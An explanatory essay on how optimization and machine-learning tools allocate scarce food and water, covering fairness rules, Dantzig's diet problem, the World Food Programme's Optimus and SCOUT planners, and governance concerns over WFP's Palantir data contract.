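# Whose preferences count when AI systems allocate food and water

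## How a computed allocation turns preferences into numbers

Computed allocation means using a computer program to help divide a scarce supply among people who want or need it. Governments use such programs to decide which households receive food aid, and aid agencies use them to plan rations. Some food charities use them to share out donated groceries, and water authorities use them to plan reservoir releases. Farm advisers use related programs to recommend crops. The methods range from arithmetic a clerk could do by hand to machine learning, in which a computer fits a formula to past examples.

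Before any of these programs can run, somebody has to state in numbers what makes one result better than another. The stakeholders are the people with an interest in how this is done. They include the recipients (the people or households that get the food, money or water), farmers, donors, staff, officials and sometimes people who speak for a river. Whoever writes their wishes into the calculation can get them wrong or leave them out.

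### What an optimizer needs

An optimizer is a program that searches the possible decisions for the one that scores best on a stated measure. Its decision variables are the quantities it can set, and its objective function is the quantity it minimizes or maximizes, such as cost or total harvest. Its constraints are the conditions every acceptable answer must meet, and data supply the remaining values. When the objective and constraints are all linear, so that twice as much food costs twice as much and contains twice the protein, the method is called linear programming.

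In a simple example, two farms share a canal that carries 100 units of water. The decision variables are *a*, the water for farm A, and *b*, the water for farm B. The constraint is that *a* + *b* cannot exceed 100. The data are each farm's gain per unit of water, say 3 tonnes of grain for farm A and 1 tonne for farm B. Most of the argument is about the objective function, which this example does not yet specify.

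Even this simple setup contains judgements. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that anyone who chooses a decision variable assumes that some decision-maker has certain options, without asking whether that person ought to have them. When we write down *a* and *b*, we assume that the canal operator may move water between the farms and that nobody further downstream has a claim to it.

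### Scores, matches and simulations

Writers on the subject often call all such programs AI. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, use the term for any model or algorithm that can support a decision. But they also distinguish a prediction step, which estimates something unknown, from a decision step, which picks the best action given the estimates. The distinction is worth keeping because the two steps fail in different ways.

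A predictive score belongs to the first step. One common kind in aid programmes is the proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's poverty from traits that are easy to observe, such as its size or housing. The score doesn't determine who gets aid until an official sets a cut-off. In record matching, a program links entries in different databases that it classes as belonging to the same person or household, and an official may then stop a payment because of the link. A simulation works out what would follow from a proposed decision. A water district could simulate an equal split using thirty years of past river flows and count the years in which farm B's crop fails, but someone would still have to decide how many failures are too many.

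Scores and matches produce two kinds of mistake. An exclusion error is refusing someone who meets the programme's criteria, and an inclusion error is accepting someone who does not. Suppose a programme is meant for the 200 poorest of 1,000 households, and the formula picks 200, of whom 140 are among the poorest. That makes 60 exclusion errors and 60 inclusion errors. If officials loosen the cut-off and accept 300 households, they might reach 170 of the right ones, which would halve the exclusion errors to 30 but raise the inclusion errors to 130. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many wrong acceptances are worth tolerating to avoid one wrong refusal, and the formula does not include that number. Both errors are measured against the programme's own criteria, so refusing a hungry family that the criteria leave out does not count as an error.

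### Three ways to share 100 units

In the canal example, the district could choose any of several objective functions. One is total gain, 3*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the units of water given to farms A and B. Each unit produces three times as much gain at farm A, so maximizing the total gives A all the water.

Another is the sum of the logarithms of the two gains, with equal weights. A logarithm grows ever more slowly, so a farm's first units count for much more than its last, and doubling either farm's gain adds the same amount to the sum. Since log(3*a*) equals log 3 plus log *a*, farm A's advantage becomes a fixed amount that doesn't affect which division is best, and the farms get 50 units each.

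The district could also make the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. That happens where the gains are equal, at 3*a* = *b*, so A gets 25 units and B gets 75.

| What the district maximizes | Water to A | Water to B | Gain to A | Gain to B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Sum of logarithms | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Smaller gain | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 150 |

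Economists call the first rule utilitarian, the second proportional fairness and the third maximin, or max-min. All three allocations are Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can improve one farm's result without making the other's worse, and so is every other split that uses all the water. Pareto efficiency rules out waste, such as giving A 50 units and B 40 while 10 go unused, but it does not help choose between 100–0 and 25–75.

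*Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) defines an allocation as proportionally fair if no alternative gives some parties a total percentage gain larger than the others' total percentage loss. If farm A gets 60 units and farm B gets 40, moving ten units from A to B lowers A's benefit by about 17% and raises B's by 25%, so the 60–40 split is not proportionally fair. A 50–50 split is, because any move from it raises one farm's benefit by the same percentage as it lowers the other's.

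The three rules are points on one scale. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives the formula, known as alpha-fairness, which adds up each party's gain raised to the power 1 − α and divides the sum by 1 − α. At α = 0 this is total gain, at α = 1 it is replaced by the sum of logarithms, and as α grows without limit the answer approaches max-min. For the two farms, α = 0.5 yields 75 units for A and 25 for B, and α = 2 yields about 37 and 63. Choosing a rule now means choosing α, which looks more technical but is no easier. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) reports that it is often unclear beforehand which α suits an application, and that the usual practice is to solve the problem for several values and see whether any result looks satisfactory. That judgement is left to whoever reviews the results.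 Some alternatives use a parameter that is easier to explain. One that *Operational Research* (2023) describes favours the worst-off until this reduces total gain by an unacceptable amount, which someone still has to define, and then moves some stakeholders to the utilitarian rule.

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, make a serious case that the right rule follows from how far one person's gains can be compared with another's. Suppose the district records farm B's gain in a unit a tenth the size, so that the 1 becomes a 10. Nothing has changed in the fields, yet the total-gain rule now sends all the water to B, and the max-min rule gives A about 77 units instead of 25. Only the logarithm rule still gives each farm 50. Adding gains together makes sense if a unit of gain means the same at both farms, and max-min makes sense if the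 levels of gain are comparable. If each farm's gain is on its own scale, only the logarithm rule (or, equivalently, maximizing the product of the gains) still works.

Shilov and colleagues think irrigation is of that last kind, since soils and crops differ so much. When they weight each farmer by water rights, the product rule divides water in proportion to those rights, as many irrigation systems already do.

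This narrows the options considerably, but only after somebody has decided what is comparable. Shilov and colleagues accept that this can be "a deliberate decision guided by politics, social agreements, and public sentiment". Their result for gains that are not comparable also needs a fixed benchmark for measuring each farm's gain, and the benchmark affects the allocation. If farm A spent 30 on seed before the season and the district subtracts that from A's gain, the equal split becomes 55 for A and 45 for B. A district that cannot verify what farmers spend will probably leave seed out, and A will receive five units less.

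### When the books are wrong

Suppose the district has adopted the equal-weight logarithm rule, and its books list 120 units of water when the canal will carry only 100. The program computes 60 units for each farm, and the district promises them that amount. The operator serves farm A first, so A gets its 60 units and B gets the remaining 40.

The rule treated the farms equally, and the program calculated correctly. The whole 20-unit error fell on B because of the order of delivery, which is not in the objective function. If the books had been correct, each farm would have received 50 units. The error also raised the total gain from 200 to 220 by moving water to the more productive farm, so a district that monitored only the total would mistake the error for an improvement.

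The same wrong entry would have hurt someone else under a different rule. If the district had maximized total gain, it would have promised all 120 units to A and none to B, and A would have borne the shortage. If it had used max-min, it would have promised 30 units to A and 90 to B, and B would have received only 70.

The gain figures can be wrong too, and farmers may have reasons to misreport them. Under the total-gain rule, farm B could take all the water by reporting a gain of 4 per unit. Under max-min, a farm gets more water by reporting a lower gain. If farm A reported 1 instead of its true 3, its water would double from 25 units to 50. Neither lie would change the allocation under the logarithm rule, which is a practical advantage.

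Laufer and colleagues observe that designers must choose whether to ignore measurement error or build the uncertainty into the model. The district could plan for the flow it expects in a dry year, or write in a rule for sharing shortages. Either would help farm B more than a better solver. At the end of the canal, B's farmer can see only that 20 fewer units arrived than promised. To find out what happened and contest the shortfall, the farmer would need the books, the flow gauge reading and the delivery order.

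### Where a preference can enter, and who controls it

The objective function is one place to put a preference. In practice preferences arrive by several routes, and different people control them.

- A weight is a number that sets how much one person, group or goal counts against another in the objective function. If the district counts farm B's gain four times over, the total-gain rule sends all the water to B. Analysts usually choose the weights, perhaps with an official's approval, and outsiders seldom see them.
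- A constraint can guarantee farm B at least 30 units. The total-gain rule then gives A 70 and B 30, for a total of 240. Each unit reserved for B costs 2 in total gain, and solvers report this price (the "dual value") as a matter of routine. No benefit to A, however large, can buy the reserved water back. Legislators, engineers and nutrition experts usually set constraints.
- People can vote, either on whole plans or on many small comparisons from which a program builds a model of each voter, as stakeholders of a food rescue organization in Pittsburgh did. Whoever picks the voters and words the questions has much of the control.
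- In an auction farm A could profitably pay up to 3 per unit and farm B up to 1, so A would normally win. The bidders control their bids, but a bid also depends on what the bidder has to spend. American food banks bid for donated food in a currency made for the purpose, and there the organization that issues the currency decides who starts with how much.
- The law may settle the order. In the western United States the rule of prior appropriation serves older water rights in full before newer ones. If B holds an older right to 80 units, A gets 20, whatever each could grow. Legislatures and courts control this route, along with claimants who may have died a century ago.
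- Past decisions can serve as training data. A program that learned from ten seasons in which a manager gave A 60 units and B 40 would tend to go on doing so, whether the manager's reason was the soil or a friendship. Former officials supplied the preference without knowing it, and whoever selects the records decides which of them count.

A preference can also fail to arrive by any route. The best-known illustration comes from the early years of linear programming.

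### The diet problem

In a 1945 article on the cost of subsistence, the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest set of foods that would meet an adult's nutritional needs for a year. The decision variables were the amounts of 77 foods, the constraints were nine nutritional requirements, and the objective was cost at 1939 prices. Stigler knew of no method for finding the exact answer, so he used trial and error and arrived at a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans that cost $39.93 a year.

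The mathematician George Dantzig then devised the simplex method, a general procedure for solving linear programs, and Stigler's problem was its first large test. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days on it in the autumn of 1947. They found a minimum cost of $39.69, which was 24 cents below Stigler's figure.

The data were much less exact than the answer. Stigler had asked what counts as an apple, since the vitamin C in 100 grams ranged from 2.0 to 20.8 units depending on the variety. His article also noted that official low-cost diets cost twice as much as his. The difference is a rough price for whatever the officials cared about beyond the nine requirements.

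The cheapest menu can depend heavily on limits that have nothing to do with nutrition. *The Diet Problem*, a small example in the NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization, restricts a menu of corn, milk and bread to set ranges of calories and vitamin A and to at most ten servings of each food. The cheapest menu is 1.94 servings of corn, ten of milk and ten of bread, for $3.15. If the limit on milk and bread is raised to eleven servings, the cheapest menu contains no corn and costs $2.99.

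The absurd diets came later, from a different model. In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to use a computer at the RAND Corporation to choose his meals. He capped the calories at 1,500 a day and, instead of trying to save money, maximized "the feeling of feeling full", which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods and promised his wife, Anne, that he would eat whatever diet the model produced.

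The first answer was a slightly odd but conceivable diet plus 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source had listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so in the model every gallon counted as solid, filling food. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list. The next day's diet included 200 bouillon cubes. He tried four in a cup of hot water, spat out the brine and asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no upper limit for salt. The doctor replied that "most people had enough sense not to consume too much". Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. The next diet included two pounds of bran, and when he limited the bran, two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced it. Then Anne took some ideas from the printouts and put him on a diet she devised herself, on which he lost 22 pounds.

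Dantzig wrote this account almost forty years later, and the amount of vinegar seems inconsistent with the calorie limit. Vinegar has well over 100 calories a litre, so 500 gallons would contain more than a hundred times the 1,500-calorie limit. Either the table also had the wrong calories for vinegar or the quantity was exaggerated in retelling, but the explanation of the error is sound in both cases.

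The vinegar and the bouillon came from different faults. Vinegar had a wrong entry in the data, which anyone could have corrected by looking up the true value, without any opinion about what Dantzig liked or needed. The bouillon result could occur even with correct data, because nobody had written down a limit that everyone took for granted. More careful measurement of bouillon cubes would never have supplied that limit, so somebody had to taste the result and object. Bran and molasses show the trouble with repairing such gaps one at a time. As long as the objective stayed the same, the program moved to the next food that scored well on it.

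Dantzig could find these faults in a few days because he had built the model and also had to eat the diet, and Anne was there to overrule it. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought the experiment was crazy. "We solve models to obtain optimal schedules of activities for others to follow," Fulkerson objected, not for ourselves. When a model plans for others, as is usual, the people who have to eat the diet have no access to its constraints.

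Later researchers tried to put taste into the model in advance. The agricultural economist Jerry Foytik found that nutritional minimums alone led to a diet of six or seven cheap foods, which many American families would not accept, and added palatability requirements as constraints. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* moves taste into the objective function. It estimates how much people like each food from how often and how much of it they eat, then maximizes that liking within a budget and dietary requirements. Foytik's approach relies on an expert to decide what is tolerable, while the második at least starts from evidence about the eaters, though someone still has to choose whose likes to measure.

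Least-cost diets are now a standard tool of food policy. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Bank publish the cost of a healthy diet for most countries, and *Are healthy foods affordable?* (Masters, Wallingford and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about $3 to $4 a day, adjusted for price levels, in rich and poor countries alike. The current method picks the cheapest items in each of six food groups, eleven in total, and doesn't need linear programming. It deliberately leaves out taste, because its purpose is to distinguish people who cannot afford a healthy diet from those who could but eat something else. That is a sound reason to leave taste out of a statistic, but a weaker one for leaving it out of a ration that people have to eat. The model in *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters, Silva and colleagues, 2021), which was built for rations from the World Food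 Programme, the United Nations' food-aid agency, defines demand as nutritional requirements.

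## The World Food Programme's ration optimizer

The World Food Programme (WFP) traditionally chose the contents of a ration, then looked for the cheapest way to deliver it. Optimus, the planning program that Peters and colleagues describe, works out the ration and the delivery plan together. It grew out of a spreadsheet analysis of WFP's Syrian operation in 2013. Georgia Tech and Tilburg University helped build the first prototypes in 2014, and by 2025 WFP had used the program in 44 operations.

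The optimizer uses mixed-integer linear programming, a form of linear programming in which some variables can only be yes or no, such as whether WFP buys from a given supplier in a given month. The core model uses no machine learning, and WFP staff run it through a web application.

### From a daily ration to a shipping plan

The main decision variables are the rations *R*ₖ, the number of grams of each food *k* that one person receives per day. The model tracks eleven nutrients: energy, protein, fat and eight vitamins and minerals. For each nutrient, the basic form of the constraint multiplies every food's ration by its content of that nutrient per gram and requires the total to reach the daily requirement. For example, 400 grams of wheat supplies 1,320 of the 2,100 kilocalories a person needs and about 49 of the 52.5 grams of protein, but no vitamin A, vitamin C or iodine, so the solver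 has to add other foods.

A second equation calculates how much of each food a delivery point needs by multiplying the number of recipients there by the number of feeding days and the daily ration. A daily ration of 400 grams of wheat for each of 10,000 people comes to 120 tonnes over 30 days. Adding one gram to that ration adds 300 kilograms to the total, which WFP has to buy and move through ports, warehouses and roads with limited capacity.

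The solver compares foods by their cost on arrival. In Nigeria, WFP had been paying an average of $0.36 a kilogram for sorghum and $0.24 for wheat. Transport and other costs brought the totals to $0.86 for sorghum and $0.87 for wheat. A planner who looked only at purchase prices would have filled the ration with wheat, although sorghum was better value across the eleven nutrients.

The optimizer usually minimizes the total cost of the operation. Staff set WFP's other aims as constraints, called goals. A planner might ask for a plan that covers all nutrient needs, buys 30% of the food locally and takes no more than three months to deliver, and the solver finds the cheapest plan that qualifies. Earlier versions let staff optimize other measures directly, but the developers removed this option because it made solving 3 to 20 times slower. They also have a better reason to minimize cost, since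 a cheaper ration lets WFP feed more people with the same money.

The program cannot choose the ration and the number of recipients at the same time, because the freight equation multiplies the two and a product of two unknowns is not linear. So when the program is choosing the ration, someone at WFP has to enter the number of recipients first.

### Who reports what people eat

The solver produced diets much like Dantzig's when it had only nutrient and cost data. Diets from test runs included half a kilogram of peas or 200 millilitres of oil a day. The developers then interviewed nutrition experts and ration designers and turned their "unwritten rules" into limits for the general ration.

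| Food group | Permitted daily amount per person |
|---|---|
| Cereals | 250 to 500 grams |
| Pulses and vegetables | 30 to 130 grams |
| Cooking oil and other fats | 15 to 40 grams |
| Blended foods, such as a wheat and soya mix | up to 60 grams |
| Meat, fish and dairy products | up to 40 grams |

The rules also require at least 5 grams of iodized salt and keep energy, protein and fat within 10% of the requirement.

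These limits set the amount of grain but not the kind, so WFP officers add constraints of their own, such as at least 300 grams of rice, or no split peas where people don't accept them. Peters and colleagues recommend adding such constraints for each population, since tastes may differ between tribes or countries of origin. In practice, local experts review a draft plan and point out what would not work, and the next run includes their objections. For example, they might object to sorghum, even if it is cheap, because the people receiving it don't know how to prepare it.

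Unlike Dantzig, the staff who object to a draft plan don't have to eat the food in it. A good field officer may know local cooking very well, but recipients can't enter their preferences into the program directly. A constraint is also a crude way to record a taste. It can forbid split peas or allow them, but it can't express that people would tolerate them once a week.

Donors and governments also have preferences, which they can back with money or law. Many donors prefer cash and vouchers to sacks of food. In one operation, the cheapest plan delivered 33% of the food by voucher, and raising that share to 70% cost another $0.9 million, or 4.4%. Managers had to decide whether the benefits to local markets and recipients were worth the extra cost. During the southern African drought of 2016, restrictions on genetically modified crops helped steer WFP's planned maize purchases towards Argentina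 and Mexico.

Donors can also act on the analysis. According to WFP, staff in Bangladesh used Optimus to show donors at a meeting that refugees' diets needed fortified cereals, and the donors agreed to add $0.50 per person per month to the refugees' cash payments.

Recipients who get cash choose their own food, so nobody needs to report their tastes. The developers used data from Mali to test a version of the model that could give each location either food or unrestricted cash. The cost fell 13%, from $20.22 to $17.65 per person per month, and about 53% of recipients got cash. However, nutrition also fell by the model's own measure. The food ration scored 100%, while the cash recipients' purchases averaged 73%, which puts the average for the whole operation at about 86%.

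The lower score does not prove that people with cash were worse off. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that dignity and control over one's own food are hard to put into a model like this. The calculation also assumes that people eat exactly what they buy.

### The same basket for everyone

The paper makes several value judgements explicit. Every recipient of a given type gets the same basket, and everyone is fed. A cost-minimizing program that could exclude people would start with those in remote places, who cost the most to reach. Peters and colleagues consider that unethical.

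They apply the same principle when money runs short. They report that WFP typically prefers to give everyone a less nutritious basket than to give the full basket to fewer people. This is close to the max-min rule in the canal example, because nobody's ration falls below anybody else's. But equal rations can still leave some families hungrier than others, because two families with identical parcels may have very different amounts of other food at home.

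It also applies only within one type of recipient. Young children, nursing mothers and newly arrived refugees have different needs, and the model optimizes the basket for one type at a time while holding the others fixed. Optimizing them all together is mathematically possible, but WFP rarely does it because someone would have to weight one group's needs against another's, and those weights are hard to quantify. Staff still make that trade-off, without assigning explicit weights, when they decide what the fixed baskets contain.

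The model uses a nutrient value score to measure how far a basket falls short of nutritional requirements. The score is the average share of the requirement that the basket covers for each of the eleven nutrients. Anything above 100% counts as 100%, so extra protein cannot make up for missing iron. All eleven nutrients have equal weight, so a basket that covers 95% of every requirement gets the same score as one that covers ten requirements in full and only 45% of the vitamin A. A basket with no vitamin C at all can score 91%. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the score can hide a missing nutrient, and in 2021 they were working with WFP's nutritionists on a better one.

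The weakness matters because the last few percentage points of nutrient coverage are expensive. In one operation, covering 100% of nutrient needs cost $10.8 million a month, while covering 95% cost $8.8 million. If the full budget was available, WFP could use the difference to reach 15–20% more people. Whether that is a good exchange depends on which nutrients make up the missing 5%, but the cost curve shows only average coverage.

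### Iraq and Yemen

In October 2015 WFP's office in Iraq, which often ran short of money, asked for a ration that would provide as many kilocalories as possible from the donations it received. The developers worked through the constraints with field staff, ran hundreds of analyses and offered seven alternatives to the existing family parcel. Hein Fleuren, one of Peters's colleagues, presented the alternatives in a 2019 talk. The table gives three of them alongside the original parcel.

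| Basket | Changes from the original | Kilocalories per day | Cost per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 1,844 | $13.13 |
| Without sugar | No sugar, fewer chickpeas, horse beans in place of split red lentils, more bulgur, oil and wheat flour | 1,881 | $11.68 |
| Adopted | Less rice, fewer chickpeas, horse beans in place of split red lentils, more bulgur and wheat flour | 1,841 | $11.54 |
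| Cheapest | As adopted, but with more oil and no sugar | 1,761 | $10.89 |

The adopted basket cost 12% less than the original and supplied three fewer kilocalories. Both covered 69% of nutrient needs. The planners passed over the sugar-free basket, which cost $11.68 and supplied slightly more calories per dollar, so they evidently cared about something besides calories. They may have thought families would miss the sugar, but Peters and colleagues don't give a reason.

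With 800,000 people receiving the parcel, the change was worth about $1.3 million a month, and more than $25 million in total for 2016 and 2017. Calling the full amount a saving slightly overstates it because, according to Fleuren's slides, the expected funding would not have covered the original basket, so without Optimus, WFP would have had to cut something else.

Peters and colleagues also report "positive feedback from the beneficiaries" about the new foods and ration sizes, but they offer no supporting evidence, such as a survey, a number of respondents or a list of questions. Several of them worked for the WFP unit that built the tool. The feedback may well have been positive, since the changes were modest and field staff had vetted them. But people who depend on a food parcel have reasons not to criticize it to whoever hands it out. Counting how many families ate the horse beans and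 how many sold them or gave them away would provide much better evidence.

In late 2015 WFP was feeding three million people in Yemen and wanted to reach six million, a million of them with cash. Managers asked the developers to keep the same foods and change only the amounts. The developers chose amounts that matched standard packaging, so that workers in a war zone could hand whole sacks and bottles to each family of six.

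The main product was a table that Peters and colleagues call a beneficiary matrix. Each row is a possible basket, each column is a level of funding, and each cell gives the number of people WFP could feed. With $55 million a month, WFP could give four million people the current basket. Giving it to five million would take $70 million a month. Alternatively, $55 million a month would feed five million people on a basket with 80% of the required kilocalories and a nutrient score of 90%.

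The thinner basket is below the 90% floor for energy in the model's standard rules, so the planners must have relaxed that rule. The matrix shows that feeding a fifth million people means giving the first four million less food. It doesn't rank the two uses of $55 million, so managers and donors have to decide between them. WFP updated the matrix every few months as its operation expanded, and by 2019 the agency was reaching 13 million people in Yemen.

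### Learning taste from data

Maragno (2020), in *Optimization with machine learning-based modeling*, argued that the experts' limits on food groups were unlikely to capture subjective taste and could lead to rations far from what recipients would choose. A ration also either meets the limits or fails them, with no degrees in between. Maragno proposed having recipients rate many different baskets, training a model to predict the ratings, and placing the trained model inside the optimizer. If *x* is the list of food amounts and *h*(*x*) is the predicted rating, the new constraint is that *h*(*x*) must be at least a chosen minimum.

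However, no such ratings were available, and collecting them would have taken too long. Maragno therefore generated 650,000 baskets by computer and scored each one with a formula. Baskets score higher the closer they are to the midpoints of the experts' ranges for the five food groups. Under this formula, the ideal daily ration is 375 grams of cereals, 80 of pulses and vegetables, 27.5 of oil, 30 of blended food and 20 of meat, fish or dairy.

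The trained model therefore learned a version of the expert limits that Maragno had criticized. Only the group totals affect the score, so 375 grams of rice and 375 grams of sorghum count as equally palatable, even if no one can cook the sorghum.

Maragno and co-authors developed the method further in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021), using Syria as their example. They introduce the case as learning from data that reflect local people's opinions, but soon explain that a simulator produced the data. It generated 121,589 baskets, and a function based on suggestions from WFP experts scored each one from 0 to 1. None of the ratings came from recipients. The researchers rightly note that the procedure would be the same with survey data, and a survey would be the obvious next step.

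Their experiments did uncover a problem that real ratings would not remove. An optimizer searches for the cheapest basket that passes, so it tends to find baskets that the trained model overrates. One of the models used gradient boosting, a method that combines many simple predictors. Its mean squared error was 0.006 in ordinary validation and 0.250 on the baskets the optimizer picked, which means its predictions for those baskets were typically off by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accepting only baskets that are mixtures of ones in the training data reduced the error to 0.017.

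In another experiment, the researchers trained 25 decision trees on different samples of the data. When a basket had to pass all the trees, instead of at least half, actual palatability (still the score from the experts' function) rose by 11.3% and cost rose by 2.5%.

A later paper, *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025), sets a minimum palatability score of 0.5 to make the baskets "culturally and socially acceptable". A mathematical guarantee can ensure that a basket meets this minimum with high probability, but only asking people can show whether the score matches what they like.

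### Best guesses

The freight equation also shows how a wrong entry affects recipients. Suppose the list for a delivery point has 10,000 names but 11,000 people live there. The plan would show every requirement as met, but the 120 tonnes of wheat would come to about 364 grams a day each instead of 400. If staff hand out full rations until the wheat is gone, the last thousand people get nothing.

Peters and colleagues describe humanitarian data as typically poor or nonexistent. They built Optimus around figures that WFP was already collecting for budgets, payments and reports, and made many inputs optional. For the first three years, staff assembled the data by hand in Excel. WFP automated the work during 2018 and 2019, and hundreds of data sets now refresh every night. In *UN World Food Programme*, Peters, Silva and colleagues (2022) describe Optimus and the data platform, DOTS. They credit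 WFP's investment in planning and analytics with savings of more than $150 million.

Staff regularly check the model by entering the current plan and comparing the model's costs with the country office's budget. Any mismatch points to a cost the model has left out or estimated differently. The check cannot reveal a population figure that is wrong in both the model and the budget.

As of 2021 the model also did not account for uncertainty. It treated each price, delivery time and capacity as a single number, which WFP's experts confirmed as their best guess at the time. Exploratory work by master's students found that it was feasible to use robust optimization, which looks for plans that still work when the guesses are somewhat wrong. The developers put it on hold because decision makers would have found the plans harder to understand and therefore harder to check. That is a reasonable argument,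 since the main safeguard against a bad ration is that local experts can object to it, and they need to understand a plan to do so.

During the southern African drought, the cheapest plan at the prices of the time bought about 30% of the food on international markets. If local and regional prices rose by 10%, the best share was 40%, and if they doubled, it was 78%. Keeping to the plan based on the original prices could then cost up to $700,000 a month more than necessary. WFP could not wait to see whether prices rose, because international purchases took up to two months longer to arrive. The developers found these effects by rerunning the model with different prices, so this method depends on someone deciding to test them.

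### SCOUT and the cuts of 2026

WFP has since added SCOUT, a tool for an earlier stage of the supply chain. WFP describes it as "optimization AI" that plans sourcing and delivery as far as the recipient country. SCOUT covers the agency's central stock of food. The decisions it supports include what to buy, where, when, and how to store and deliver it, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UNDC Digital Transformation Expo on Agriculture & Food Security*. SCOUT does not set rations, though the foods in the regional warehouse presumably affect which rations a country office can afford. A WFP article republished by allAfrica (2026) lists prices, transport costs, lead times and access constraints as the factors it takes into account, and does not mention recipients' tastes.

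SCOUT saved $2 million in 2024 and $4.2 million in 2025. WFP expects it could save more than $25 million a year at full scale, which is about 0.2% of the $13 billion the agency needed for 2026. These savings are useful but far too small to make up for the loss of funding.

WFP expected 318 million people to face crisis levels of hunger or worse in 2026. It planned to reach 110 million of them with the $13 billion, as allAfrica (2025) reported. That is about $118 per person for the year, compared with about $41 if the money were spread over all 318 million. Cutting everyone's ration has advantages when the shortfall is small. It treats people alike, and staff don't have to decide who loses food, which avoids the exclusion errors those decisions bring. But when there is money for only a third of the people in need, it could leave everyone with too little to live on.

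In its outlook for 2026, WFP reported that almost all its operations had cut food and cash and had also narrowed the groups they helped.

The largest cuts in the Palestinian territories that year reduced the number of recipients. WFP's *Funding shortfall forces the World Food Programme to cut food assistance* announced that the agency was halving the number of people it supported in the West Bank, although needs there had more than doubled since 2023. Zampano (2026), in *WFP will halve West Bank food assistance*, reported on 1 September that WFP was supporting 1.5 million people in Gaza and might have to make cuts there too. In October, WFP reduced its assistance in Gaza by about a third, and half a million people lost theirs. Half a million is a third of 1.5 million, so the cut seems to have come entirely from dropping people, with little change in rations for the rest.

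The plan for 2027 is also consistent with fuller rations for fewer people. According to WFP's *World Food Programme Sets Out 2027 Plan to Assist 91 Million People*, the agency is seeking just over $12 billion, or about $132 per person, which is some 12% more than in the plan for 2026. Fuller rations could explain that increase, but so could higher prices or a shift towards countries that are expensive to reach, so the figures don't establish that WFP has adopted fuller rations for fewer people as a general policy. In Gaza and the West Bank, however, it no longer followed the preference that Peters and colleagues reported in 2021 for reducing everyone's ration before dropping anyone. Optimus could have calculated the cost of both options, as it did for Yemen, but officials still enter the number of recipients before the solver starts.

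## Oversight of the World Food Programme's data and its Palantir contract

Optimus gets its data from DOTS, the Digital Operations and Transformation System, which WFP runs on software from the American company Palantir. Palantir also works for the US military, intelligence agencies and immigration enforcement, and privacy campaigners have objected to its work for WFP since 2019. WFP uses another system, SCOPE, to register recipients and manage distributions. WFP and its critics disagree about whether recipients' data pass from SCOPE into Palantir's software, and outsiders have few ways to check.

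### How Palantir came to supply DOTS

DOTS combines data that different parts of WFP keep in separate systems. It runs on Foundry, Palantir's data-integration software. When WFP announced its partnership with Palantir in 2019, it expected Foundry to let staff at headquarters and in the field analyse programme and operational data in one place.

Suppose a buyer in Nigeria enters the price of a 50-kilogram bag of sorghum as the price per kilogram. After the nightly refresh, Optimus will use a sorghum price that is fifty times too high, and will probably drop sorghum from the ration. A planner who knows Nigerian prices would notice that, but could easily miss a 10% error.

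WFP and Palantir began with a pilot in 2017. Its application combined nutritional values, sourcing locations, delivery times and food costs, according to Common Dreams' *Breathtaking and Terrifying* (2019). These are also the main inputs to Optimus. WFP credited the pilot with $30 million in savings, according to Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics*, and promised that Palantir would not see data that could be linked to specific individuals.

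The five-year partnership that followed in February 2019 was reportedly worth $45 million. Three days after the announcement, Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re: Palantir Agreement* (2019) warned that the partnership could seriously damage WFP's reputation and undermine the rights of the people it serves.

Palantir reportedly provided the software pro bono. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from civil society groups, also cites $2.5 million in contracts for related support between 2017 and 2024, found on a UN procurement site. Even donated software can be expensive to replace. WFP said in a job advertisement that it was "investing heavily" in Foundry, and the more of its planning runs through Foundry, the more it would have to rebuild elsewhere.

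### The leaked audit and the renewal

WFP's Inspector General, who heads its internal audit and investigation offices, also had concerns. On 7 August 2026, the journalist Jessica Le Masurier reported for France 24 and PassBlue on a leaked internal audit from August 2025. The auditors raised "high priority" concerns about privacy, risk management and a lack of proper guidelines, according to *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026), a petition by Tech for Bad, a group that campaigns against ties between aid agencies and technology companies.

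The auditors, quoted in the open letter, found that WFP had not adequately addressed key privacy concerns that both staff and outsiders had raised about DOTS. They also found no "clearly defined exit strategy", which would normally set out how WFP could get its data out of Foundry, what would replace Foundry and how long the change would take. Without one, WFP is in a weak position if Palantir raises its price, changes its terms or withdraws.

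The Inspector General's public account is milder. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2026) summarizes a 2025 audit of data platforms that led to 13 agreed actions, four of them high priority. The audit's overall rating was "some improvement needed", the second-best of four grades. The auditors wanted WFP to govern DOTS better, define high-risk personal data processing and assess SCOPE's privacy risks. This may be the leaked audit, given the subject and the year, but the summary doesn't mention Palantir or an exit strategy, so a member of WFP's Executive Board who read only the summary would not have learned of either problem.

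WFP renewed the partnership for another five years anyway, though sources disagree about when. Kimery (2026), in *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*, reported on 10 August that WFP was preparing to renew, and a day later Tech for Bad expected it to sign that month. The September open letter dates the renewal to July. Perhaps the two sides agreed in July and signed in August. In mid-October the Global Digital Justice Forum still wrote that WFP had "reportedly" renewed.

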